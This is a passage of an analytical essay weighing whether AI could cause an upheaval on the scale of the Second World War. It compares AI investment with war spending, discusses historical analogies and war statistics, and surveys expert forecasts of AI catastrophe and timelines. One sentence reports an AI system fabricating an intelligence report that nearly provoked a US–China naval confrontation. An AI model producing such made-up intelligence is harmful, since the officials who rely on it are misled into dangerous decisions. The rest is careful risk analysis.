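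Private finance also makes AI easier to stop in one way, because investors can lose confidence and withdraw. State projects tend to keep going once they have started. American officials learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project, but the work continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Tooze is right that the political pressures differ, but that difference may not make AI harder to restrain than the bomb was.

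### AI spending and war spending

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* compares the AI boom to the Second World War itself. It claims that within a few years the industry may be spending more on data centres, adjusted for inflation, than the United States spent on fighting the war. A footnote explains that this compares a single year of data-centre spending with the war's most expensive year, which it puts at $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in 2025 dollars, based on answers from two AI chatbots. That figure may be somewhat low, because American military spending was about $83 billion in the 1945 budget year, which is closer to $1.5 trillion when adjusted by consumer prices.

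The Congressional Research Service calculated in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) that the United States spent $296 billion on the whole of the Second World War, or $4.1 trillion in 2011 prices. That is about $6 trillion today. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. If they raised that by a quarter every year after inflation, their annual spending would pass the chatbots' estimate of the war's peak in 2028 or 2029 and the higher estimate in 2030. Their total for 2026–30 would be about $5.95 trillion, roughly what the United States spent on the war.

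The claim is therefore plausible in dollars, though not all of this spending is on AI. But it is misleading as a comparison of upheavals, because the American economy is now roughly ten times as large as in 1944. The war cost the United States about 1.3 times its 1944 output, whereas the same $6 trillion is less than a fifth of its 2026 output.

| Programme | Share of a year's American output at its height | Who paid |
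|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 42–45% | The government |
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4% | The government |
| Apollo Moon programme | About 0.4% | The government |
| Railway boom of the 1870s | 2–3% | Private investors |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | A little over 2% | Companies and their lenders |

To match the war effort of 1944, AI investment would have to reach about $13 trillion a year, about 18 times the amount planned for 2026. Even the $1.8 trillion that the companies would invest in 2030 would be about 5 per cent of American output.

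Railways are a much closer match. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, says the railway boom was the last time private investment in a new kind of infrastructure reached 2 to 3 per cent of output, and that the AI boom terrifies him. The railway boom ended in the panic of 1873, when the failure of a bank that had invested heavily in one railway set off a financial crisis and a long slump. The railways stayed in use and eventually transformed the American economy.

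Low spending does not rule out a large upheaval, however. The Manhattan Project's share of American output was less than a hundredth of the war effort's, yet the project permanently changed relations between great powers. The war effort also shows how quickly a government can redirect an economy when its leaders believe the country's survival is at stake. Investors alone probably wouldn't put two fifths of American output into AI, but a government that feared losing a race to superintelligence might try.

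### Should we give up on analogies?

Tooze's larger complaint is that familiar analogies comfort people who are unsure about the future, because they already know how those stories end. Fascism lost the war, the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. In *What times are these?* he asks why anyone should assume that precedent is relevant at all. There is a good statistical reason for his suspicion, because everyone who writes history belongs to a society that survived it, so a disaster that left no survivors cannot appear in the historical record.

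Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on technology policy at the University of Oxford, makes a similar argument in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. She thinks comparing AI with printing, the Industrial Revolution or the internet gives people a false sense of security, because it suggests society already knows how to cope. In her view, AI differs from all three in its speed and scale, how long its effects last, and how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for them.

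These are good reasons to distrust reassuring analogies, but they apply equally to frightening ones. Comparing AI to the conquest of Mexico can make an AI takeover seem more familiar than it is, and comparing it to Hiroshima can make a disaster seem like the natural next step. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) accepts that it is odd to look to history for guidance on something unprecedented, but recommends studying more episodes rather than none. Many writers on AI rely on the slow electrification of factories, but Krugman would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and to the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early.

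Without history, we would have very little evidence about how societies respond to upheaval. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a network, but no experiment can show whether a parliament would tax AI profits in time, or whether a president would believe that a cyberattack was an accident. Economists have to assume the answers to such questions in their models. Even Tooze relies on the past, contrasting AI with the Manhattan Project to explain what is new about it and warning about its finances in terms borrowed from earlier bubbles.

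Recent AI incidents can partly substitute for evidence from earlier upheavals. Rosen told journalists that the United States had been about to board a ship, at the risk of a confrontation with China, because of an intelligence report that turned out to have been made up by an AI system. Such incidents involve AI itself, but they are few, outsiders can seldom check the details, and none has yet led to a large upheaval.

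History is more reliable evidence about people than about technology. Governments in 1945 feared their rivals more than a weapon that threatened them all, and governments today show signs of doing the same. This evidence will remain useful as long as people make the important decisions, but even the best historical case would be a poor guide if AI systems came to make them instead.

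## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Historical cases can show how an upheaval might happen, but not how likely one is. People estimate the likelihood either by counting how often similar events have happened or by asking forecasters. Counting works best for wars, which were common long before AI.

### How often wars this large happen

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new one began about every two years. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million, not counting the civilians who made up most of that war's dead. If wars keep starting at the same rate and with the same mix of sizes, there is a 43 per cent chance of at least one as large as the Second World War in any hundred years, or roughly 6 per cent in a decade.

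The sizes of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, so extreme cases are rare but much more common than for something like height. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights followed such a distribution, with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them could see thousands of tiny people in a row and wrongly conclude that giants did not exist.

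For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate implies that the chance of a war killing at least x people in battle is proportional to x^−0.53. Doubling x multiplies the chance by 0.69, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.30. A war as large as that of 1939–45 is therefore consistent with the pattern of other wars, and a larger one is possible. If the pattern continued, the next war to reach the size of the Second World War would have a 69 per cent chance of killing at least twice as many people in battle. But the data include only one war that large, and the pattern must break down at some point because the world's population is finite.

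Steven Pinker and others argue that great wars have become rarer since 1945. Aaron Clauset tested this claim by counting wars that killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every thirteen. When he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940–2003. The peace would have to last about another century before statistics alone could show that it was more than luck.

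The two sides also measure violence differently. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which makes recent decades look safer. Clauset replies that this assumes wars grow in proportion to population, and that there is little evidence they do. Clauset's own test could easily miss a real decline, because there have been so few large wars. Nuclear weapons might have made great wars rarer but far deadlier, and we can't tell how those effects balance from a record without a nuclear war.

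Some strategists are much more pessimistic about the next ten years. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from late 2025. More than 40 per cent expected another world war within a decade, about the same share as in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). This is the share of respondents who expected a war, not an estimate of its probability. The question defined a world war as a conflict between great powers on several fronts, without mentioning deaths. Only 22 per cent expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon in that time, so at least two in five of those who expected a world war must have expected one in which no nuclear weapons were used.

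No survey appears to have asked how likely AI is to cause an upheaval as large as the Second World War. The closest questions are about much larger or much smaller events.

### Surveys from 2022 and 2023

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. IFLScience reports that 73 per cent agreed that automation could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 36 per cent agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

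A researcher who put the chance of a destructive upheaval at 2 per cent could reasonably call it plausible, so the 36 per cent figure isn't necessarily a sign of alarm, though news reports often quote it as one. The statement also left out people using AI as a weapon. About 5 per cent of eligible researchers responded, and more than half of the respondents were from the United States. Still, twice as many respondents found a transformative upheaval plausible as found a destructive one plausible.

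According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and collected forecasts from experts and "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The 169 participants tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9 per cent, while Longterm Wiki gives the experts' figure as 20 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were about 2 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for AI experts.

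The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the typical answer was 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent, according to IFLScience. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that such speculation distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, but that objection is about priorities and doesn't show that the 5 per cent estimate is wrong.

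A better reason for doubt is that small changes in wording greatly changed some of the answers. One group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave the same chance for 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

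### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

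| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

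The institute's report gives no single figure covering both slow and rapid progress, but a rough estimate is possible. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert in 2025 expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario, and 28 per cent to choose the slow one. Treating those shares as probabilities, and assuming a risk of between 2 and 10 per cent in the remaining cases, gives an overall chance of between 4 and 8 per cent by 2100.

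This estimate depends heavily on how the scenarios are described. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) argued that even the slow scenario in the panel's first survey described something close to human-level AI. If panellists still had that description in mind in 2026, the figures in the "slow" row may be too high for a world in which AI hardly improves.

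A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, roughly three times the share killed in the war and twelve times the lower threshold of 70 million. The chance of a disaster on the war's scale must therefore be at least as high as the panel's figures. If AI disasters varied in size as wars do, the panel's 2 per cent chance of one that killed at least a tenth of humanity would imply about a 4 per cent chance of one that killed at least 3 per cent, and about a 7 per cent chance of one that killed at least 70 million people. But nobody knows how the sizes of AI disasters would vary. People who mainly fear a full loss of control expect it to kill nearly everyone, so lowering the threshold would raise their estimates only slightly.

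Panellists thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If progress is rapid, panellists gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast is relevant to the loss of political power, although those democracies could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

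#### Comparing AI with electricity and agriculture

The panel thinks a transformative upheaval is far more likely than a destructive one. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked where AI would rank in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24 per cent that it would be a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would be comparable with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

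The top two levels of Silver's scale are closest to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and together they come to 35 per cent. The comparable figure in 2025 was 32 per cent, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Even a technology on the level of electricity could transform society as much as the war did if its effects arrived within about a decade, but Silver's scale ranks technologies by how much they change society, not how fast.

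### Higher estimates

Some experts give much higher figures for the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

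"Catastrophic" included events much smaller than the Second World War. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large harm to something like democracy. A million deaths is about a seventieth of the lower threshold, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of a year's world output. The risks also overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up.

Even so, Saeri and colleagues' experts seem more worried than the institute's panel. The panel's answers imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, which is lower than the chance those experts gave to one category of risk. Some of the experts may have been thinking mainly of political harm, which did not count as a disaster in the panel's question.

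Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes estimates that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023. He saw a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that time. Most people would stay alive in more than half of the cases covered by the second figure.

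### When advanced AI might arrive

The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, AI had to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of employing people. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures by the 80 per cent gives an overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

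The AI Futures Project expects such systems much sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought forward by about a year and a half their median dates for AI that at least equals the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. They now thought the time horizons METR measures were doubling every four months or so, instead of every five and a half. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, at 80 per cent success. At his doubling rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rests on one person's judgement about what programming requires, which no benchmark has tested.

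The strict definition may explain part of the gap between the panel and the project, but probably not most of it.

### Why long discussions changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion narrows such differences by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

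Participants could explain the other side's arguments reasonably well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason for their disagreement. They also disagreed little about the next few years. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but even one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

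The larger disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics thought societies usually change slowly and respond to danger, and they wanted strong evidence before believing that AI would be an exception. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people would be dangerous by default, so they saw less need for a precedent. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years, so much of their dispute about this century is about timing. Over that longer period, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

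### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

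The institute's panel made a similar mistake in 2026. In April and May its median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

But predictions about AI replacing people have often been far too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than read scans.

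This record is a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat earlier than the median expert does, and to be more cautious about forecasts of how soon it will change society. It doesn't help much in estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one.

### Combining the four routes

Someone who trusted a forecast for each route would still have to combine them. Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that economic disruption, war between states, mass killing and the loss of political power each had a 3 per cent chance of causing an upheaval as large as the Second World War by some date. If the routes were independent, the chance of avoiding all four would be 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 88.5 per cent, which leaves an 11.5 per cent chance of at least one. If either all four happened or none did, the total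 would be only 3 per cent.

| Chance of each route | Total if independent | Total if they coincide fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 10% |

The routes are not independent, since all of them become more likely if AI becomes much more capable. But this may lower the total only a little. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of very capable AI, and each route has a 6 per cent chance if it arrives and none otherwise. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, and the total is 11 per cent, almost the same as if the routes were independent. If very capable AI had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but each route then had a 30 per cent chance, the total would fall to 7.6 per cent.

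The probabilities assigned to each route usually matter more. Reducing every route from 3 to 1 per cent cuts the total by about two thirds if the routes are independent, and nobody can measure these probabilities accurately enough to choose between the two figures. It is also easy to count the same disaster twice, for example by including a war that began with a depression under both economic disruption and war.

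A single total also mixes the two senses of the claim. An estimate of the probability of destruction alone would include economic disruption and the loss of political power only when they led to mass death, and the probability of such cases might be well below 3 per cent.
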